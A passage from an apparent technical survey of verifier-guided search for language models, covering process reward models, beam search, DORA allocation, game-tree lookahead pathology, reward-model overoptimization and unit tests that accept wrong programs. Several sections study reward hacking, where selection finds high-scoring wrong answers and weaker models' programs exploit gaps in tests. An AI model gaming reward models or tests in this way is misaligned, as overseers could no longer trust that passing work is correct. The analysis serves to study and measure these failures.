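These figures do not show that steering is worse than best-of-n, because the theorem only gives a lower bound on steering's failure rate and does not compare the two methods. Errors also compound without a verifier. If only one continuation in sixteen stays viable at each step, an unguided solution lasts ten steps about once in a trillion attempts, so a greedy search that lasts 0.6% of the time is far better.

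The product also assumes that mistakes are permanent. Joo and Klabjan define a prefix as viable if some correct solution begins with it. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost no prefixes, because a later step can retract an earlier one. It is useful only if "non-viable" means the generator is very unlikely to recover. The product overstates the loss when the generator often corrects its own errors.

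### Beam width and the quality of the generator

A beam that keeps w prefixes loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones. The bound therefore replaces the chance that one non-viable candidate clears the cutoff with the chance that at least w do, which comes from a binomial distribution. With w = 4 and the same sixteen candidates, the best value of the bound falls from 20% to 5%.

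The table gives exact risks for four cases in which every non-viable candidate trails every viable one by 2σ. The last column assumes that each of the ten steps has the same mix of candidates.

| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Prefixes kept | Risk of losing all viable prefixes in one step | Chance of lasting ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 41% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 11% | 30% |
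| 4 | 12 | 1 | 6% | 54% |
| 10 | 150 | 1 | 10% | 34% |

Keeping four prefixes helps a great deal, but a search that starts with a single viable prefix still fails within ten steps 70% of the time. A better generator helps more. If four of the sixteen candidates are viable, even greedy search stays viable for ten steps more than half the time. A weak generator hurts the search in two ways, because it supplies fewer viable candidates that might score well and more non-viable ones that might score well by luck.

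A weak generator may also produce no viable continuation. If each of N independent continuations stays viable with probability p, the probability that none does is $(1-p)^N$. Joo and Klabjan add this term to their one-step bound, which they average over the possible numbers of viable candidates. At p = 1/16 and N = 16, all sixteen continuations are non-viable 36% of the time. With the same Γ and λ as before, the total risk is at least 44% per step. At p = 1/4, all sixteen are non-viable 1% of the time.

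Sampling more candidates reduces the chance of drawing no viable continuation, but Joo and Klabjan warn that it also adds non-viable candidates that the verifier may score too highly. More candidates can still lower the overall risk. In the last row of the table, ten times as many candidates, with the same proportion viable, reduce the one-step risk from 41% to 10% because the number of viable candidates also grows. Best-of-n also improves with more candidates when the scores of correct and wrong answers have equal Gaussian spreads and correct answers have the higher mean.

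Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance can therefore explain why steering often fails, but not why it would get worse with more computation. That would require errors with more structure, such as a wider spread among non-viable prefixes or mistakes that many candidates share.

### Errors that continuations share

In the cookie problem, the opening "4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies" is wrong but scores well. A PRM takes the whole solution so far as input, so that line is part of the input for every continuation. If the PRM misses the error in one continuation, it will probably miss it in the others, so the scores of sixteen continuations are not sixteen independent checks of the opening.

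Suppose that a fraction ρ of the noise variance belongs to the branch and the rest to the individual continuation. The average of m scores from that branch has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging sixteen scores instead of using one reduces the variance from σ² to 0.53σ², and more scores cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². Taking the highest score is worse than taking the average, because the result contains the full shared error plus the largest of the sixteen individual errors instead of their average.

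The harm from such an error depends on how much of the remaining search goes to the overrated branch. Suppose a verifier overrates branch A, where each continuation has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer, compared with 20% for branch B. If the search has sixteen independent continuations left and puts them all on A, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1-0.99^{16}$, or 15%. An even split raises it to $1-0.99^8\times0.8^8$, or 85%, and putting all sixteen on B gives 97%. Splitting evenly therefore loses far less than trusting the wrong score. These figures measure only coverage, the chance of generating a correct answer, and the system still has to select it.

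Joo and Klabjan state that their independent-noise assumption does not cover shared errors, and they analyse those separately. They treat the verifier's error as a smooth function of the prefix, so that similar prefixes get similar errors. Let $K_{ij}$ measure the similarity of prefixes i and j, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones, and let B limit the size and roughness of the error function. The largest possible total error over a set S of kept prefixes is

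$$B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}.$$

This is 2B for four unrelated prefixes, because their errors cannot all be as large as possible together, and 4B for four identical ones. A beam of near-copies therefore depends much more on one judgement being right than a beam with the same number of unrelated prefixes.

Their maximin search rule subtracts this quantity from the sum of the scores. A further theorem gives a condition under which the rule rejects a beam that has lost every viable prefix. Suppose that the weakest kept prefix has similarity of at least α to the rest of the beam, and the best viable prefix at most β. The rule rejects the beam if the viable prefix scores less than $B(w-1)(\alpha-\beta)/w$ below the weakest kept one. With w = 4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, that margin is 0.45B. The theorem proves only that some other beam does better under the rule, so the winning beam may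 still contain no viable prefix.

### When to spread effort and when to concentrate it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, ask how a search should divide a fixed number of *rollouts*, meaning continuations sampled from partial solutions. If candidate i leads to a correct answer with probability $p_i$ per rollout and receives $B_i$ rollouts, the chance of at least one correct answer is

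$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)^{B_i}.$$

Because $p_i$ is unknown, the search relies on a PRM score, rescaled to a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues represent the uncertainty about $p_i$ with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities, whose mean is $w_i$. A parameter κ sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that mean. The score is reliable when κ is large, but if κ is small, $p_i$ could be almost anything.

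The Beta distribution has a convenient property. After r failed rollouts from candidate i, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{\kappa w_i}{\kappa+r}.$$

If the candidates' $p_i$ are independent, and rollouts succeed or fail independently given the $p_i$, the best plan assigns each rollout in turn to the candidate for which this value is highest, where r is the number of rollouts already assigned to that candidate. When κ is large, the value hardly falls with r, so the leading candidate's value remains the highest. When κ is small, a single failure is strong evidence against a candidate, so the next rollout should usually go to a different one.

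Suppose the verifier scores branch A at 0.6 and branch B at 0.3, while their true success rates are still 1% and 20%. The plan for sixteen rollouts depends on κ as follows.

| Trust in the scores | Rollouts to A | Rollouts to B | Actual chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 11 | 5 | 71% |
| κ = 10 | 14 | 2 | 44% |
| κ = 100 | 16 | 0 | 15% |

All three plans favour the wrong branch, but the one that relies least on the scores does the least damage. If the scores had been accurate, concentrating on A would have been right.

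Wang and colleagues derive the general pattern. As κ grows without limit, every rollout should go to the top-scoring candidate. As κ approaches zero, each candidate either always succeeds or always fails, so one rollout is enough to find out which. The search should then give one to each of the highest-scoring candidates until it runs out of rollouts or candidates, and any left over can go anywhere. In between, with k candidates and N rollouts, and scores rescaled to add up to 1, the best allocation is roughly

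$$B_i\approx(N+k\kappa)\,w_i-\kappa.$$

The formula is close to proportional when κ is small, and moves rollouts from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones as κ rises. A candidate with a negative result should get no rollouts.

This analysis covers allocation in a single round, where rollouts run to a final answer. In practice, a search usually extends each candidate by one step and scores it again, so it can change its allocation later. This helps only if the later scores add new information, and they add less when they share errors with the earlier scores.

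### Near-duplicates and DORA

The analysis also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently, but in practice many candidates follow the same approach in slightly different words. Wang and colleagues call such an approach a reasoning direction, and show that allocating rollouts candidate by candidate gives too many to directions that many candidates share.

Their main comparison is with REBASE, an earlier method that gives each candidate rollouts in proportion to $e^{R/T}$, where R is its PRM score and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the allocation favours high scores. A direction with $k_j$ candidates, all scoring $R_j$, therefore receives a share proportional to $k_j\,e^{R_j/T}$. Suppose that directions A and B have equal scores, but seven of the eight current candidates belong to A. REBASE gives A fourteen of the sixteen rollouts, and the chance of a correct answer is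 44%. Treating each direction as one unit gives each eight rollouts and raises the chance to 85%.

The effect can build up over a search because the rollouts from one round become the candidates of the next. Suppose the verifier overrates A by 0.05 at every step. With REBASE's temperature of 0.1, the ratio of A's candidates to B's grows by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, each round. After ten rounds A has about 148 candidates for every one of B's, ignoring rounding. If the search counted each direction only once, the ratio would stay at 1.65 to 1. When all of A's continuations share one scoring error, the search compounds that error over ten rounds as if each round had brought new evidence for A.

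The correction that Wang and colleagues propose is *DORA*, short for Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation. After each step, it works as follows:

1. A separate embedding model turns each candidate into a vector that represents its meaning, and DORA computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair.
2. DORA gives each candidate a uniqueness weight, $\gamma_i=e^{S_{ii}/T_s}\big/\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/T_s}$, with the temperature $T_s$ set to 0.01. A candidate with no close neighbours has a weight near 1, and each of five identical candidates has a weight of 1/5.
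3. It multiplies each candidate's REBASE share by this weight, rescales the results to add up to 1, and allocates the rollouts in those proportions.

If the grouping is perfect, five copies of a solution each get a fifth of the weight and together count as one candidate, so the method treats each direction equally. The low temperature makes the grouping strict. A neighbour with similarity 0.99 counts as about a third of a copy, and one with 0.95 as less than a hundredth. Two solutions that make the same mistake in different words may therefore count as separate directions.

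Wang and colleagues prove that DORA is optimal if all candidates in a direction have the same score and the weights match the group sizes exactly. They maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms of the allocations, not the chance of a correct answer. They also assume that the number of candidates in a direction is unrelated to its quality, whereas majority voting treats that number as evidence of quality. Discounting copies protects against a popular mistake, but it also discards some evidence for a popular correct approach.

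In the DORA experiments, a 7-billion-parameter PRM guided three small generators, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a US mathematics competition, using budgets of 16 to 256 rollouts. The system chose its final answer by a vote weighted by PRM score, and the team averaged results over five runs on MATH500 and ten on each AIME exam. DORA had the highest accuracy for every generator and budget. The table below compares the computing resources the methods used with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH500. DVTS, the diverse method, divides the candidates into separate groups and keeps the best in each.

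| Method | Rollouts | Accuracy | Total computation (FLOPs) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 256 | 63.6% | 2.86 × 10¹⁵ | 345 |
| DVTS | 256 | 62.0% | 3.03 × 10¹⁵ | 253 |
| REBASE | 256 | 67.4% | 3.11 × 10¹⁵ | 490 |
| DORA | 64 | 68.7% | 0.89 × 10¹⁵ | 124 |

DORA matched or slightly beat REBASE with a quarter of the rollouts and less than a third of the computation, even though the embedding model used about a quarter of DORA's total computation. Its lead over REBASE grew with the budget and was larger on the harder MATH500 problems. Both patterns fit the hypothesis that copies accumulate over long searches, which Wang and colleagues proposed but did not test separately. Sampling without steering was significantly less accurate than the methods in the table, so these results favour steering with a good allocation rule over not steering.

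### Deeper search in game trees

Researchers studying board games had found a similar paradox by 1980. A game program usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions there. It then works backwards using *minimax*, which assumes that the program will choose the highest value on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Chess programs played better when they searched deeper, and most people expected this to be true of any game.

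Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of games, the chance of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This happens because all the available moves increasingly end up with the same value. The proof assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent and follow the same distribution.

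A simplified calculation shows how repeated choices wipe out the differences. Suppose that each position has two moves, and that the program gives each position at its search limit the top score independently with probability x. After one player takes the higher of two values and the opponent takes the lower of two results, the probability of the top score is

$$\big(1-(1-x)^2\big)^2.$$

Repeating this step from x = 0.5 gives 0.56, 0.65, 0.77, 0.90 and 0.98, and from x = 0.6 it gives 0.71, 0.83, 0.95, 0.99 and almost 1. If losing positions start at 0.5 and winning ones at 0.6, ten levels of search give both the top score nearly every time, so the program has to guess between them. Starting values above 0.382 move towards 1, and those below it move towards 0. This threshold falls as the number of moves per position rises, which let Nau (1983) prove, in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and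 an Alternative to Minimaxing*, that games with enough moves per turn show the effect under fairly general conditions.

The effect also appears in a playable game devised by Judea Pearl. Two players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, estimated positions by counting the ones. With fifteen moves left, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for one that looked ten moves ahead. The estimates became much more accurate near the end of the game, so the deeper search did worse despite having better information.

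The effect disappeared when Nau modified Pearl's original game, in which the values of neighbouring positions are independent. In Nau's version, each move shifts a position's strength slightly, so positions reached from the same point tend to have similar strength, as in chess. With fourteen moves left, accuracy in this version rose from 87.7% at depth one to 98.1% at depth twelve.

Pearl found another condition, reported in Nau's 1983 paper. In one class of games, the effect occurs unless the estimation error falls by more than half with each extra level of depth, but it disappears if some lines of play end early at random. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) tested a related idea. A program that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree got worse with depth, while one that recognised them at various levels did not.

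Nau also tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats the estimates as probabilities of winning and combines them by multiplication. The new rule avoided the effect in Pearl's game and chose correct moves more often than minimax, but it won only slightly more often in a tournament of 3,200 games.

Later work found the effect outside artificial games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) identified situations that produce it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. According to the summary of that work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the effect is strongest when positions have many moves, when nearby positions differ greatly in value, and when the estimates take only a few distinct values. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time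 Path Finding* (Bulitko and Luštrek, 2006) describes it as a practical problem for route-planning programs.

The 8-puzzle and route planning are closer to mathematical reasoning than chess is, because they have no opponent. A language model's search never has to choose the lowest value for an opponent, so Nau's argument about alternating choices does not apply directly. The conditions that remove the effect are more useful here. Recognising wins early is like having an exact check partway through a solution, such as a proof checker that confirms a lemma. Estimates with few distinct values resemble the coarse scores of judging models, which also produce ties.

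Similarity between neighbours helps in game trees but can do harm in verifier-guided search. In Nau's modified game, neighbouring positions have similar *true values*, so a good estimate of one is informative about the others. But if the continuations of a flawed opening share a *scoring error*, each new score repeats the same wrong information.

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse decisions with more computation. They generated two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. In a winning position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and the *critical rate* is the chance that any other move loses it. They varied this rate and, for each setting, ran 500 games with 10 to 100,000 search passes. At a critical rate of 1, more passes led to worse decisions with every setting they tried. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

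For a critical rate of 1, they also proved that the search can get worse even with the true value of every position it visits. If it explores too evenly, it averages values over whole subtrees, and deep in the tree the share of winning positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one. The proof requires an extremely strong preference for exploration, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower levels. Exploring widely protects a search against a mistaken score, but if the search averages everything it finds, an accurate score can have too little effect on the result.

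## Experiments that draw more complete answers

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on 100 solutions to each grade-school word problem, then used it to rank as many as 3,200 solutions per problem. Accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions. The training set contains relatively few examples of mistakes that occur only once in several thousand solutions. This fits their explanation that the search had begun to find wrong solutions with high scores, but they inferred this from the accuracy curve and did not test it separately.

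In their other results, the verifier's benefit depended on the amount of training data. With a small training set, using a verifier did no better than fine-tuning the generator and taking a single answer. With the full set of about 7,500 problems, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator without one. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Such a heuristic can separate typical right answers from typical wrong ones but still accept a rare wrong answer that satisfies it.

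They also chose the final answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions when they drew 100, and with about the top 30 when they drew 3,200. With voting, one wrong solution with an unusually high score is no longer enough to decide the final answer.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Open-ended instructions have no answer key, unlike word problems, and paying people to judge thousands of responses is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model as the judge. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward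 models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used best-of-n to choose the response with the highest proxy score, and recorded that response's gold score.

To measure how hard the search was pushing, they used the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner among n, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other n−1 responses must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winning responses. Since log u averages −1/n for a winner, the result is

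$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 3.6 at n = 100, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues took the square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and found that the gain in gold score over an average response followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, so the larger experiment was a real forecast, and the formula passed.

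Past its peak, the curve falls slowly as the number of samples grows. If the peak is at n = 1,000, the formula predicts a loss of only 9% of the peak gain at n = 60,000, because sixty times as many samples raise d by less than a third. The gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. Drawing a few times too many samples therefore wastes computation but loses little quality.

Independent Gaussian noise would produce the linear term, since d is close to $\sqrt{\log n}$ for large n. Such noise alone causes no decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed, which the β term represents, mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn to favor longer answers because they were better in its training examples, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curve, and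 they do not identify which features the proxies overrated.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. With the generator fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the number of training comparisons at 90,000, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β strongly affect the best number of samples. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak gain and the peak's d both double, so the KL at the peak quadruples. A peak at 11 samples would move to about 1,100.

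More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow as clear a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to search, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

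The generator's size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion one because its responses were better to begin with, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

These numbers apply only to best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also trained generators against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, and found that this method used far more KL both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. They conclude that KL can't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, and they list beam search among the methods that still needed testing. A best-of-n curve therefore can't be used to set a safe KL limit for a search that steers unfinished answers.

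### The limits of a synthetic gold standard

A gold model provides as many consistent labels as an experimenter wants, so the design can isolate the effect of imperfect learning. The proxies learned from error-free labels of the same quantity that the experiment measured, but the search still found responses that they scored too highly. Imperfect learning is therefore enough to produce a decline, even without careless or biased human judges.

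The same design cannot detect an error that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, their scores rise together while a human reader would see the answers getting worse. The gold and proxy models here had the same GPT-3 architecture, which makes shared errors more likely, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. They also note that human labels can differ from what people want, a second source of overoptimization that the experiment leaves out. Both problems suggest that the measured peak could come later than the true one. The formula also doesn't carry over directly to right-or-wrong problems, because it allows quality to fall without limit, whereas accuracy cannot go below zero.

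Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and looked for the pattern in data size that Gao and colleagues had missed. They first derived a limit. Suppose the true quality of responses is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the KL divergence, no selection rule can gain more than

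$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In this model the data contain no information about any other response, so the best possible choice is the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws. More samples help only until K reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. The bound predicts a plateau, and any decline must come from a reward model that uses its data badly.

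A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, this peak grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for growth as $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for growth as M. Growth as log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, though the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ was the better fit for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed, which partly answers the worry that real judges are inconsistent.

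Because growth is this slow, each further improvement needs many times more data. The theory also roughly predicts how large the search budget should be. Since K is about log n, the useful number of samples should grow as a power of M, between the square root of M and M. However, if a proxy's gold score was still rising at 8,192 responses, its true peak would be higher than the recorded one, and the judge was again a reward model.

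### Coverage and selection over thousands of answers

Researchers can use mathematics problems to directly compare how often a generator finds a correct answer with how often a verifier picks one out. When Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of 100, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose about 17 times as much as the accuracy of the answers chosen by their best selection method.

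Selection is hardest on the problems that yield a correct answer only with extra sampling. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, 10,000 attempts contain about ten correct answers and 9,990 wrong ones. For best-of-n to succeed even half the time, a correct answer must be about a thousand times as likely as a wrong one to reach the top scores.

In October 2026, Yano and colleagues reused the same collection of answers with better verifiers. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with problems from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. They scored the answers with six recent reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. To estimate accuracy at each n, they repeatedly drew n of the 10,000 answers and selected the highest-scoring one.

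They published the mean and variance of each reward model's scores on three sets of answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH, and the much weaker Pythia-12B on MATH. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On GSM8K, for example, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave correct answers a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. The two exceptions to the variance pattern both involved Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model.

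The Gaussian condition for overoptimization is that correct answers have a higher mean score but wrong answers have a wider spread. Yano and colleagues found this in 71% of individual cases. In roughly another 10%, wrong answers had both the higher mean and the wider spread, which should make accuracy decline from the start. Averaged over all problems, accuracy still rose as the number of answers grew to 8,192, with each of the four reward models in their detailed results. Accuracy declined on a subset of problems that they classed as cases of reward hacking. They report that such cases were especially common with a fifth reward model, RAMO.

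| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Reward-hacking subset, n = 32 | Reward-hacking subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Part of the explanation may be that many crossovers lie beyond 8,192 answers. Another part may be the shape of the score distributions. Variance counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, but only answers with high scores can be selected. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side. The GSM8K example is one of these, so much of its large variance comes from wrong answers that the reward model scored very low, and these do no harm. On the Pythia answers, a Gaussian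 curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 9% of the wrong-answer distributions from the same reward model, compared with 41% for a skewed version of the curve. The comparison of variances is therefore a warning sign, but it overstates how often accuracy will fall.

Drawing 8,192 answers instead of 32 improves results on most problems but makes them much worse on a minority, and a benchmark average shows only the net gain. The table's last two columns don't show how common these losses are, because they cover only problems already classed as hacking. The answers also come from older generators, and the scores of current models' wrong answers may be distributed differently.

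### A stopping rule without labels

The system should stop sampling if more answers will lower its accuracy on a problem, but it doesn't know which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore use the scores alone to estimate which answers are correct and which are incorrect. After each new answer, their rule fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to all the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the curve with the lower mean has the wider spread, the rule calculates the crossover n* and stops once the number of answers has passed it. It never stops before 32 answers, because the approximation behind n* is poor for small samples.

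The table compares the rule with ordinary best-of-n at a budget of 8,192.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with the rule | Reward-hacking subset, no stopping | Reward-hacking subset, with the rule | Sampling saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
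| Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule's clearest benefit is that it draws a fifth to a third fewer answers with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It reduces the decline in accuracy but does not prevent it. In the reward-hacking subset, accuracy with the rule is still 5 to 8 points below that of a fixed budget of 32 answers. However, a fixed budget of 32 would be 3.5 to 6 points worse overall, because most problems benefit from more samples. At equal average compute, the rule also beat five variants of an earlier stopping method once the budget reached 128 answers, but at 32 it was level with them or slightly behind.

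The rule's weak point is its assumption that the higher curve represents correct answers. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. They consider this mostly harmless, because the mistake made the rule stop a search that would have recovered, but only in 1.4% of cases. The rule can also fail on hard problems, where the first 32 answers may all be wrong. If one answer in a thousand is correct, the first 32 include a correct one only 3% of the time. When they include none, the two fitted curves describe two kinds of wrong answer, and the calculated n* has no connection with the real crossover.

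### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on resampling until acceptance for computer programs. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests acted as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. After removing tasks with faulty tests, they had 150 tasks from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP from models of widely varying ability.

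One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also rounds each number down to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so the program passes them, but it fails the extended tests, which include decimals. Other false positives failed on empty lists or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and this share fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. This limits how much repeated sampling can make up for a weaker model. If GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of a weaker model's accepted programs that are correct, the weaker model cannot match GPT-4o with any number of attempts. This was true of several models. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval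 tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. In support, they found that false positives also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well. But part of the pattern follows from the formula for the ceiling. The ceiling is lower for a weaker model even if its wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests than a stronger model's.

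The measured ceilings may be too high, since the extended tests could still miss some bugs. They also depend on tests written by people. The experiment does not cover tests generated by a model, which can also reject correct programs, though a working programmer would often have to rely on them.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the "false positive rate" rose with the number of attempts. They use the phrase for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which differs from f, the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. The rise looks puzzling because the attempts are independent, so on any single task the fifth program is as likely to be correct as the first.

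The mix of tasks still waiting for an accepted program changes as attempts continue. These collections have many easy tasks, many hard ones and few in between. Most easy tasks finish in one or two attempts, so a system on its third attempt is probably working on a hard task, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this process, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The tests therefore reject 10% of attempts at easy tasks and 65% of attempts at hard ones. Applying Bayes' rule after each rejection gives the following.

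| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Share of programs accepted on this attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| Many | nearly 100% | 63% |

Within each type of task, the share never changes. It is always 4% for easy tasks and 63% for hard ones.

### The price of a mistake

Accuracy does not fall just because a growing share of accepted programs is wrong. Resampling stops at the first accepted program, so a later attempt can never replace a correct program with a wrong one. It can only supply a program for a task that would otherwise have none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong program is compared with no program.

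Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, each task without an accepted program a value of 0, and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They replayed their 200 samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders and averaged the total for each limit on the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even when computation carried no penalty, and with high enough penalties the best limit was zero.

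Their small model separates the ceiling from the downturn. The next table follows the same 58% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Average value if a mistake costs 1 | Average value if a mistake costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

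Accuracy rises with every extra attempt and levels off at 72%. The tests' false positives cause this ceiling, which doesn't depend on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The downturn appears only in the last two columns. If a mistake does c times as much harm as a success does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while wrong programs make up less than 1/(1+c) of those newly accepted. When c is 1, the limit is 50%, so the second attempt is worthwhile but the third is not. When c is 4, the limit is 20%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile.

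This differs from the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw with a learned verifier, where accuracy itself fell and wrong answers carried no extra penalty. Best-of-n compares each new answer with the highest-scoring one so far, so a single wrong answer with a higher score can replace a correct one.

The best number of attempts in practice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one, which Stroebl and colleagues did not try to measure. A hidden bug in security software may do far more harm than a correct program does good, while a programmer who reviews every result may lose only a few minutes to a wrong one. The best number also depends on the generator. The share of wrong acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those models when mistakes did little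 harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

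## Experiments in which the verifier steers the search

### A ranking that reversed

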